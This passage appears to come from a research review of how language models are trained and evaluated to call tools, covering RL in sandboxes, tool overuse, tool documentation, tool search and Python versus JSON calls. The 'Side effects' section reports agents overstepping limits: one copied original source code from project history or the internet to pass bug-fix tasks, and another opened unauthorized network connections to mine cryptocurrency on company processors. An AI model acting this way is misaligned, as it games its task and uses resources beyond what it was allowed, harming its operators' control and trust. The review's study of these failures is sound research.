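They then used reinforcement learning to train this model and Qwen3-Coder inside the container. The training data consisted of questions about passages from encyclopedias, fiction, news, social media and similar sources, and had nothing to do with coding or the test subjects. The passages were in files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to find them. The reward again depended on the final answer. Multiple-choice answers had to be correct, while free-form answers were scored by their overlap with a reference text. A run that ended without an answer got zero.

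This training raised the small model's mathematics score in the container from 32.5% to 53.3% and its chemistry score from 49.3% to 63.3%, while its average number of turns fell to 7.0. Text-only reinforcement learning on the same data left its mathematics score in the container at 33.1%. Putting the passages in the prompt instead of in files gave 37.7%, so having to search for the material seems to have mattered. The training with files also raised the model's mathematics score without the container, from 46.0% to 51.0%.

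Qwen3-Coder gained less, improving by 12.2 points on long documents but losing 2.3 on following instructions. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a separate run of the same training setup on the small model, in which the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 51.9% to 70.2%. Those tasks came from the same dataset as the training tasks, so the result is evidence that the training method works, but not that the gains transfer to mathematics or chemistry.

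### Needless calls

A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model made one call or ten. None of the three papers directly tested how many calls were necessary, although Toolformer's comparison of call rates comes close. ReTool treats the rise in the share of answers that use code, to 98%, as a sign of skill, without checking how many of those answers needed it. LLM-in-Sandbox counts turns and tokens but not how many of them were unnecessary.

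Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, later tested ReTool's 32B model on school-level word problems. On problems it could usually solve without tools, the model still made 3.09 calls per question, and its accuracy fell from 98.08% without tools to 91.79% with them. Part of that drop may come from how the researchers sorted the questions, since they classed a question as easy if the model scored high on it without tools, but the number of calls does not have this problem.

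Zeng and colleagues also trained a 7B model with ReTool's recipe, and its calls per AIME question rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They then continued training with a reward that favored correct answers with few calls and subtracted 0.05 for each call. Across three benchmarks, this model averaged 1.7 calls, compared with 5.1 with the final-answer reward, and its accuracy was about 1 point lower. A 32B model also made far fewer calls and became slightly more accurate.

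A model can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematical ones, which benefit from Python. In one run, they put a meaningless web-index label on every factual question. When they later put the label on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0% against 84.4%), so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the problem. A penalty for calls that another model judged unnecessary reduced searches to 0.2%. Labels that suggested code had no comparable effect, perhaps because the model had made little progress on the mathematics in training.

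Broken calls can remain after training for the same reason. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found that after training with a final-answer reward, about 10% to 15% of tool calls in correctly answered runs still contained errors. They reduced these errors by training on the successful runs that had the fewest. *The Cost of Failure* (2026), which uses ReTool as one of its test settings, instead tries rewards based on the share of tool steps that are correct. These rewards target broken calls but not needless ones, which can run without errors.

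### Side effects

A call can also have side effects that don't affect the answer, such as changing a file or another computer. Toolformer's five tools only returned text, so they could do little damage. ReTool ran arbitrary Python and LLM-in-Sandbox added internet access, but neither paper tested for side effects.

Agents in training sometimes use their tools in ways their developers didn't intend. *Agent Lightning v1.0* describes a coding agent that was supposed to fix bugs in Python projects but sometimes obtained the original source code from the project's history or the internet. The developers had to hide the history and restrict network access. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a more serious case, in which an agent opened unauthorized network connections and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no task called for either. The team discovered this through firewall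 alerts rather than its training curves.

A reward can account for some side effects. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares the state of a database after the model's calls with the expected state, and subtracts points for unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The comparison can penalize an unwanted change to a record, but only in the database it checks.

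## What a model must be told about an unfamiliar tool

Developers can train a model on a tool's results only if the tool is available during training. A company that connects its own booking system to someone else's model usually has to rely on a written description. Meta trained Llama 3 for this situation and says a function signature and docstring are enough. Experiments since 2023 support this for simple tools, but they also show that the model's success depends heavily on what the docstring contains.

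### Documentation and demonstrations

In early 2023, developers often taught a model to use tools by putting demonstrations in the prompt. A demonstration is a sample request with the tool calls that fulfil it, so it shows how tools combine to complete one task. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers could instead use documentation, which describes each tool separately and without reference to a task.

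The researchers varied both kinds of information on several sets of tools. One set had 20 image tools, which the model used to judge whether a statement about two photographs was true. Another had 200 commands from Google's cloud service, renamed so that the model could not rely on having seen them before (`gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`). The manuals for all 200 did not fit in the prompt, so the researchers used a keyword search to select the ten most relevant and cut the text to 600 words.

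| Task | Model | Neither | Demonstrations only | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (accuracy) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 69.1% | 63.4% |
| Cloud commands (F1) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Cloud commands (F1) | text-davinci-002 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when commands are missing or unnecessary. The demonstrations column shows the highest average reached with any number of demonstrations.

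For the cloud commands, documentation was far more useful than demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to it did not help. Fifteen demonstrations cannot cover 200 commands and all their options. In one case, the model was given demonstrations of copying data but not of setting a port number, so it wrote `-P`, as in a familiar Linux program. With the documentation, it correctly wrote `--port`.

Demonstrations did better than documentation alone on the photographs, where the model scored 66.5% with just four demonstrations. Hsieh and colleagues describe documentation alone as on a par with demonstrations on existing benchmarks, which is generous for this task. But with two demonstrations the model averaged only 43.1%, and its score depended heavily on which two the researchers picked. On two other tasks, documentation raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 84.13% to 92.69% (mathematics with tables)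 and from 78.25% to 79.91% (science questions).

The documentation for the image tools also contained sample calls, such as one asking what color a car is. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work without demonstrations of whole tasks, but not without any examples. Both models are also very old. Scores on the cloud commands fell when the documentation exceeded 600 words, a limit that probably doesn't apply to current models.

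### AutoTools

Even with documentation, GPT-3.5 Turbo got many of the cloud commands wrong. One remedy is to find the model's misunderstandings before a user depends on the tool. *Tool Learning in the Wild* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoTools, a system in which a model reads a tool's raw documentation and writes a Python function for it, with a docstring. A program then parses the function and compares its parameter names and types with the documentation. If they don't match, the model tries again.

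Next, AutoTools runs the function. This can be difficult when a tool needs a value that only another tool can supply. A tool that lists a film's cast, for example, may require the film's ID number. The model therefore picks suitable functions from those that have already passed and writes a short test, which might look like this:

```python
film = search_film(title="Alien")
cast = get_cast(film_id=film["id"])
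```

If the test works, AutoTools keeps it with the function as a usage example. The model later solves users' requests by writing programs that call these functions.

GPT-4 Turbo produced working functions for 3,071 of the 3,211 tools in the largest collection, and Llama 3 8B did so for 2,582. Testing functions together helped most with a set of 40 music tools, where GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 38 working functions with this step and 17 without it. The checks mainly catch code that fails to run, so a function that runs but returns the wrong information could still pass.

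On 224 new tasks that each needed at least five calls, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 65.74% of the time with AutoTools and 50.46% with the best rival method tested with that model. A task counted as a success if the model called all the required tools correctly, even if its answer was wrong. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less clear, because the paper's table lists 60.21% for both AutoTools and a rival, but its text gives 44.70% for the best rival.

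AutoTools changes both how the tools are described and how the model calls them, so its advantage doesn't come from better descriptions alone. But on a set of film tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89% with AutoTools and 63% with another method that also had it write Python but used tools that people had prepared. This suggests that AutoTools' checked functions helped.

Shi and colleagues also classified the remaining errors. The model chose the wrong tools or too few tools in 44.0% of them, misjudged the structure or type of a returned value in 30.8%, and passed nonexistent variables as arguments in 25.2%.

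### What a schema leaves out

An argument can also be wrong when it exists and has the right type. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, illustrates this with a tool that creates support tickets. Anthropic defines it in JSON, but as a Python signature it would look roughly like this:

```python
def create_ticket(
    title: str,
    priority: str = None,      # low, medium, high or critical
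    labels: list[str] = None,
    reporter: dict = None,     # id, name, contact details
    due_date: str = None,
    escalation: dict = None,   # level, notify_manager, sla_hours
): ...
```

The schema defines the date only as a string, so a model could write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". The reporter's ID could be "12345" or "USR-12345". The schema also doesn't specify when a ticket needs contact details, or how the priority relates to `sla_hours`, the number of hours allowed for dealing with the problem. Only the title is mandatory, so the schema would accept a critical ticket that alerts nobody.

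Anthropic's solution is to put sample calls in the tool's definition. It gives three for this tool:

| | Login page fails | Request for a dark mode | Update the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | critical | none | none |
| Reporter's ID and name | yes | yes | no |
| Contact details | yes | no | no |
| Due date | 2024-11-06 | none | none |
| Escalation | yes, within 4 hours | no | no |

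From examples of calls to a ticket tool, the model can infer the formats and that urgent tickets need contact details and an escalation. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Anthropic does not name the model, give the number of test calls or show the descriptions the model had without the examples.

Those descriptions matter because a docstring can convey much of what examples convey. "Use YYYY-MM-DD" specifies the date format, and "critical tickets must include contact details and an escalation" is clearer than a pattern the model has to infer from three cases. Llama 3.1's weather tool already does this for its location parameter. A description can also correct recurring errors. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Claude used to add "2025" needlessly to its web searches, which made the results worse,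 until the company improved the search tool's description.

Independent research found smaller and less consistent benefits from fuller definitions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools available through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A panel of models judged that 56% of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear. Four models then attempted up to 231 tasks using fuller descriptions written by a model. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, but success fell in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject. For three of the models, the scores with the original descriptions came from an earlier study, so differences in setup may explain part of the change. The fourth model was tested with both sets of descriptions, and its success rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21% with the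 fuller ones.

Hasan and colleagues found that removing the examples from these fuller descriptions made no statistically significant difference to success on whole tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because whole tasks can fail for many reasons besides a bad parameter. But it suggests that developers should not expect an 18-point gain from adding examples to every tool.

Longer tool descriptions can make a model perform worse. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 67.5% when the descriptions contained only each tool's purpose and guidelines for using it, and 57.5% with the full descriptions. The guidelines for one share-price tool explained that it returns the previous day's closing price, so the end date has to be a day later than expected. A function signature could not convey this. The full description added vague remarks about the tool's limitations, which may have confused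 the model.

The best content for a tool's definition also varies by model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added or removed one kind of information at a time and found that success changed by an average of 6.34 points. Removing the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points. A developer who changes models may therefore need to retest the same definitions.

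### Return values

Many tool definitions do not describe what the tool returns. Lu and colleagues examined 14 collections of tools and found input types in 13 but return types in only 5. This matters more in programmatic tool calling, where the model writes the code that processes a result before it has seen one. When the model reads each result itself, it can adapt to almost any wording or layout.

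The weather program from earlier selects cities whose forecast contains the word "rain", so it would include a city with "no chance of rain" and miss one with "heavy showers". The function's signature specifies only that it returns a string, so the model has to guess what the string contains.

More structured results cause similar errors. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that returns a customer's orders, each with a status. Suppose the model writes this:

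```python
open_orders = [order for order in get_orders(customer_id="C-17")
               if order["status"] == "open"]
```

In Anthropic's example, an order's status can only be "pending", "shipped" or "delivered". A program that searched for orders with the status "open" would run without an error and find none, and the model might tell the customer that nothing is on its way. A return type of `list` alone would not prevent this mistake, so Anthropic recommends listing every returned field with its type, possible values and unit, such as a total in US dollars.

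### Choosing among many tools

Good definitions take up space in the model's context, and a large collection of them makes it harder for the model to choose the right tool. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five services use about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

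Anthropic lets Claude load tool definitions only when it needs them. The developer still sends every definition to Anthropic's servers, but at first Claude sees only a search tool and perhaps a few frequently used tools. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the others, and the server adds the full definitions of the matches (up to five by default) to the context window. In internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

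Both models are now old, and the gain was much smaller for the newer one. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, lists support for models up to Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no accuracy figures for them. It warns that Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50, and advises against using search with fewer than ten. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenAI's Codex also searches for some tools on demand, and an agent called Hermes does so when tool definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window.

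In Microsoft's own test, search cut token use by more than 60% with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000. But the model cannot call a tool that the search fails to find. Arcade, which sells tools for agents, tried Anthropic's search on 25 requests with 4,027 tools. The right tool appeared in the results for 56% of requests with pattern matching and 64% with keyword ranking. The test was small and Arcade has a commercial interest, but it shows why vague descriptions do more harm with search, since a tool described only as "Execute order query" may never reach the model.

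Searches can also return too many irrelevant tools. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 retrieved 90.36% of the relevant tools, but about four in five of the tools it retrieved were irrelevant. Models can also find most of the tools they need and still fail many tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark with 511 tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus both found about 87% of the tools they needed but completed 33.7% and 48.8% of the tasks, respectively.

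None of these results directly tests Anthropic's accuracy gains. Shi and colleagues come closer. They shortened the list of candidate tools from 20 to 10, and success rose by 2 to 3 points. But their shorter list always included the right tools, which a real search cannot guarantee.

### When a signature and docstring are enough

Meta's claim holds best for a tool like `get_current_conditions`, which has two simple parameters, uses familiar formats and returns a short text that the model reads directly. It can also hold for `create_ticket` if the docstring explains the conventions, because a docstring can hold any rule or example the developer thinks to include. Most of the failures above happen because the developer left information out.

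The information a model gets about a tool is sometimes wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found incorrect parameter meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that make tools available through the Model Context Protocol. The model never sees the function's body, so it cannot check the description against the code. It may also favor a tool because its description is better. When several servers did the same job, models picked the one whose description met the study's standards 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

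Even a perfect description cannot make a tool do something it was not built to do. In *AT-AT* (2026), an agent had to turn on roaming for a customer's phone, but the lookup tool returned three line numbers without showing which belonged to that phone. The agent still had to ask the user and check two lines when the tools had better descriptions. When it was given a new tool that looked up a line by its phone number, the agent found the right line immediately.

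## Python programs against JSON calls: CodeAct and a 2026 comparison

A developer with well-described tools still has to choose between JSON calls and programmatic tool calling. Python might help because models are trained on a great deal of it, so they may make fewer mistakes in it, and because a program can do more in one step. The evidence for the second reason is better. Programs usually save tokens, but they don't consistently make a model more accurate.

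### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, in which the model acts only by writing Python. At each turn, the model reads a user message or the output of its last program. It may write out a plan, then either replies to the user or writes more code. The interpreter keeps its variables between turns, so a later program can use an earlier result.

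The model receives errors in the same way as results. For example, if a program looks up `report["temp"]` when the key is `"temperature"`, Python raises `KeyError: 'temp'`. The model can then print the report, find the right key and try again. In most earlier work that had models write code, a task counted as failed if the first program failed.

Wang and colleagues first tested 17 models on API-Bank, using tasks that needed only one call so that loops and variables gave Python no advantage. The models wrote the call in Python, in JSON or as text in a fixed format. Python was the best format for eight models, more than JSON or text. Open models were especially weak at JSON. Llama-2-13B, for example, got 38.1% of calls right in Python and 8.5% in JSON. But the newest GPT-4 version tested did better in JSON (82.7% against 76.7%), perhaps because OpenAI had trained it on that format.

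The second test, M³ToolEval, was the researchers' own. It has 82 tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a price on a website, and most need several calls to several tools. A model had ten turns to find the exact answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| claude-2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
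| claude-instant-1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| lemur-70b-chat | 13.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

Python was best or tied for best with 12 of the 17 models. The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" comes from gpt-4-1106-preview, which scored 20.7 points higher with Python than with text, its next best format. gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 scored 24.4 points higher with Python than with JSON. Weak models gained little from Python, since six of the eight open models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in any format.

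The test put JSON at a disadvantage, though, because the prompts for JSON and text allowed only one tool call per turn, while a Python program could contain many. gpt-4-1106-preview took 7.6 turns on average with JSON and 5.5 with Python, so it may have failed some tasks with JSON because it ran out of turns. Current services accept several JSON calls in one response, which would help when the calls don't depend on each other.

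Wang and colleagues also finetuned two models with seven billion parameters to use CodeAct. The training data included 7,139 runs by GPT and Claude models, selected to favor runs in which the model corrected its own error. The version based on Mistral rose from 0% to 12.2% on M³ToolEval, but the version based on Llama 2 stayed at 0%. The researchers suspect unusual text in Llama 2's original training data or a weaker starting model. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) later tested both versions in *PyBench* on everyday work with files, such as plotting data or editing images. The Mistral version completed 16.1% of the tasks and the Llama 2 version 18.9%, compared with 49.7% for an ordinary Llama 3 8B. They attributed the low scores to weak basic coding.

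### Typed stubs and 14 newer models

All of those models are now obsolete. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC made a similar comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL v4.

They first compiled each function's JSON schema into a typed Python stub. A stub has the tool's name, parameters and types, but its body only passes the call on. For the weather tool from earlier, it might look like this:

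```python
def get_current_conditions(location: str, unit: str) -> dict:
    """Current weather for one location"""
    return _rpc.call("get_current_conditions",
                     location=location, unit=unit)
```

In normal use, the last statement would send the call to an executor, which would run the tool. In this test, it only returned the tool's name and the arguments, which a scorer compared with the correct ones.

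In the Python condition, the prompt contained the source code of the stubs, and the model had to write one script that imported them, made the calls and printed the results. In the JSON condition, the model received the same schemas as ordinary tool definitions. A script that stopped with an error scored zero. The model could not read the error message and try again, so this test left out the self-correction that CodeAct relies on.

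The table shows the percentage of correct tasks in the main test and in a smaller test of 52 chains, where each call needs a value from the one before:

| Model | Main, JSON | Main, Python | Chains, JSON | Chains, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
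| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |

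In the main test, Python matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Python's average was slightly lower (77.0% against 78.6%) because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python. Those three models often wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a real line break, which is a syntax error in Python. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with Python and 78.0% with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each, partly because their JSON scores were low, below GPT-4o's.

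Patel and colleagues conclude that how well a model does with programs depends on its generation. Their results fit this conclusion only loosely, because GPT-5.4-mini made the line-break error and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, did not.

Errors in BFCL itself add some uncertainty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 verdicts from BFCL v4, and the experts disagreed with 40. The audited grader applied fixed rules, as Patel and colleagues' grader did, although Patel and colleagues attribute the problem to grading by a language model. The errors that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe in detail come from multi-turn tasks, however, so the error rate may be lower for the single-turn tasks in this comparison.

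### A chain of twelve calls

In their 2026 comparison, Patel and colleagues report that Python programs beat JSON calls by 18.8 percentage points on chains of 12 or more calls but had no advantage on short ones. They attribute the gap to the extra model turn that each additional JSON call requires.

A model cannot write the second call in a chain until it has the first result, so it cannot send the calls together. For a chain of 12 calls followed by an answer to the user, the count is:

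| | JSON calls | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Turns spent writing calls | 12 | 1 |
| Turns spent writing the answer | 1 | 1 |
| **Total model turns** | **13** | **2** |
| Values the model copies from one call to the next | 11 | 0 |

A chain of two calls takes three turns with JSON and two with a program, so the choice makes little difference at that length. With JSON, the model must also copy each result into the next call, and errors become more likely as the chain grows. If it copied each value correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure), it would get all 11 copies right in about 80% of 12-call chains. A program passes each value through a variable, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

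JSON calls also make the model reread earlier results. If the tool definitions and the question take up D tokens, and each call with its result takes up r, the model reads D tokens on the first turn, D + r on the second, and D + 12r on the thirteenth, for a total of 13D + 78r. With 2,000 tokens for D and 300 for r, that is 49,400 tokens. With a Python program, the model reads 5,000 tokens over two turns if the program and its output take up 1,000.

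This arithmetic makes an advantage on long chains plausible, but the evidence for the 18.8-point gap is thin. Patel and colleagues do not break down their scores by chain length, and only 10 of the 52 chains had 13 or more calls. Across all lengths, six models did better with programs, seven did better with JSON, and one tied. The averages were 85.3% for programs and 87.9% for JSON, or 88.8% and 87.1% without GPT-4.1, whose line-break errors hurt its program score especially badly here. Patel and colleagues write that all five Claude models did at least as well with programs as with JSON in every test, but on chains Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.1% with programs and 88.5% with JSON.

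The chains are also unlike real ones, because the stubs return only their own arguments. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The model's program contained these lines, shown here without the code that prints the results:

```python
f1 = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
circ = 2 * math.pi * 7
f2 = geometry_square_perimeter(side=circ)
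```

The first call returned the radius, so the program had to calculate the circumference itself. A model could not calculate a customer's account number or today's share price this way. The test therefore checks whether a model can plan the calls and work out the values between them, but not whether it can handle a result it didn't expect. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to tools whose results affect later calls.

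Programs did save time on the chains for 13 of the 14 models, taking between 32% and 96% as long as JSON calls. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with programs because it reasoned at length before writing them. Unlike in the example above, programs used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON calls. The instructions for writing programs were long, and about two-thirds of the chains had fewer than six calls.

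### Many parallel calls and many tools

A model can put independent calls in one JSON response, but it has to write out each one, whereas a program can loop over a list. On 32 tasks that each needed between 7 and 48 parallel calls, ten of the 14 models scored 100% with both methods. GPT-5 had the largest gap, scoring 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with programs. JSON responses used more tokens than programs from about 26 calls upward. At 48 calls, JSON responses used 5,097 tokens and programs used 3,535.

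Patel and colleagues then raised the number of calls each task required until Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out. With JSON, it made every call in all tasks with up to 70 calls, in 75% of those with 72, and in none of those with 100. With Python programs, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit probably comes from how Claude writes parallel calls and not from JSON itself.

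Some tasks required answering a question about the results, such as which three countries on a list have the largest populations. Models often answered these from memory without calling the tool for each country. Even a correct answer didn't show how well a model used tools, so Patel and colleagues left these tasks out of their accuracy figures.

The last test flooded the context window with irrelevant tools. The researchers gave each model 31 tasks, first with only the functions each task needed and then with 128 functions, most of them from unrelated subjects. The average JSON score fell by 2.3 points, while the average for programs rose by 5.5. This sounds like a clear win for programs, but they started much lower:

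| | Needed functions only | 128 functions |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, all 14 models | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| Python, all 14 models | 72.6% | 78.1% |
| JSON, without the three models prone to line-break errors | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Python, without those three models | 78.9% | 79.5% |

JSON remained slightly ahead even with 128 functions. Most of the improvement for programs came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which had done very badly with the short list. For the other 11 models, programs held steady and JSON lost 2.6 points, which is less than one task per model. A third method, in which the model had to look for tools in a set of files, was far less robust than either, and its average score fell by 32 points.

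### Tests with tools that return data

Other studies from 2026 used tools that return real or simulated data, so a program could pass along values the model had never seen. In HyperTool, a system by Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), the model writes blocks of code that call existing tools. The researchers finetuned two Qwen3 models to write these blocks and two more to make one call at a time, all on the same tasks. On a benchmark with live tools for finance, maps, web search and code repositories, the 8B model scored 33.3% with code blocks and 20.9% with single calls. The 32B model scored 35.3% and 24.2%. This is good evidence that programs can help, at least for models trained to write them.

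Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open-weight models without further training. They had 119 tasks in a simulated company whose 42 tools returned data and could change records. With programs, the models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Some of that saving came from a second difference between the conditions, because the models writing programs searched for tools while those making JSON calls had every definition in front of them. Success depended heavily on whether the stubs described what each tool returns:

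| Model | JSON calls | Programs, return values described | Programs, return values not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

When return values were described, all three models did better with programs than with JSON calls, although Gemma's gain could be due to chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with JSON. This supports Anthropic's advice to document return values.

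Office work produced smaller gains. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared separate tool calls, programs restricted to the same tools, and an unrestricted command line. One set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company, and the other, APEX-Agents, covers banking, consulting and law. The scores give partial credit:

| Method | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
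|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Command line | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Restricted programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than separate calls, but they raised the score in only one of the four comparisons. One reason may be that a typical program contained just two tool calls, while programs should help most with long chains of calls. The command line did best throughout, but it lets the model run arbitrary code. Mak and colleagues recommend it only where a company can isolate that code, and they recommend restricted programs where the company's rules require a fixed list of tools.

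For software development, the choice seems to affect cost more than results. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all the usual tools of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with one that runs code. Success rates changed by less than three points. With only that tool, Claude Code cost 24.6% less on computation tasks than with its cheapest alternative set of tools. It cost 14.4% more on bug fixing, though that increase could be due to chance. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) also reports similar performance on bug fixing, but agents that acted through Python took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens.

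### Errors that programs add

A program can contain all the mistakes of a single call, such as a wrong tool or argument, as well as several others. The simplest are syntax errors, which stop the whole script before it makes any call. They are more likely when the program is embedded in another format. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model to send its code either as a text argument in a function call or between two special markers. It completed 19.6% of the PyBench tasks with the function call and 58.7% with the markers. With the function call, the model often broke the format or failed to run its code.

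Other errors appear only when the program runs, such as the undefined variables and misread return values that Shi and colleagues found with AutoTools. The model may also hallucinate a variable's contents and answer without printing them, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of their agent.

On TheAgentCompany, 93.3% of separate calls succeeded but only 65.2% of programs did. One failed call can make a whole program fail, which could explain part of the gap. But if every program made two calls, each with a 93.3% chance of success, about 87% of programs would succeed, so this would not explain all of it. Mak and colleagues suggest that models have trouble coordinating calls and handling failures partway through a program. On APEX-Agents, the difference was much smaller (86.2% against 90.9%).

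Writing a program also commits the model to a plan before it has read the results. Du and colleagues recommend programs for predictable sequences, such as fetching a list, filtering it and adding up what remains. The model should read a result before continuing if the result might change the plan, has an unknown layout or requires judgment about meaning. Single calls don't need a separate format, since a program can contain just one call. The 8B model did worse when it could choose between ordinary calls and code blocks (26.9%) than when it had only code blocks (33.3%).

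Finally, a program that fails may already have done part of its work. Suppose a script meant to issue 12 refunds fails on the eighth. If the model fixes the error and reruns the whole script, it will refund the first seven customers twice. With separate calls, the model would have read the outcome of each refund before issuing the next.

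## Tool-calling programs in the Claude and OpenAI services

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell programmatic tool calling as a ready-made service. Anthropic introduced its service in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own on July 9, 2026, with its GPT-5.6 models, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In both services, the model writes a program and the company runs it, but the developer's own tools run in the developer's application. The services save many tokens on tasks that produce a lot of data, but they can cost more than ordinary calls on short exchanges. Developers also have more to check, because a program can make dozens of calls before any result reaches the model.

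### How Anthropic's service runs a script

The developer sends the tool definitions as usual, adds Anthropic's code execution tool, and marks the tools that a program may call. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes what happens next:

1. The API, the interface between the developer's application and Claude, turns each marked JSON schema into a Python function.
2. Claude writes a script that calls these functions.
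3. A container on Anthropic's servers runs the script.
4. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the API sends the tool's name and arguments to the developer's application.
5. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the script continues. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the script ends.
6. Claude receives only what the script printed, including any error message. It then answers the user or writes another script.

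The functions are asynchronous, so a script can start several calls without waiting for the first to finish. The word `await` marks a point where the script waits for a result. If the script starts 20 calls together, the application can run them all at once.

Anthropic's container runs the script, and the developer's application runs the tools. The container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access, according to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*. A script inside it cannot contact a bank directly, but if the developer has provided a payment tool, the script can call it and the application will contact the bank.

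### Twenty employees and their travel expenses

Anthropic illustrates the service with a manager's question about which team members exceeded their third-quarter travel budget. Claude has three tools. One lists a department's members, another returns an employee's expenses for a quarter, and the third gives the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people with 50 to 100 expense lines each, and Anthropic puts the total at more than 2,000 lines.

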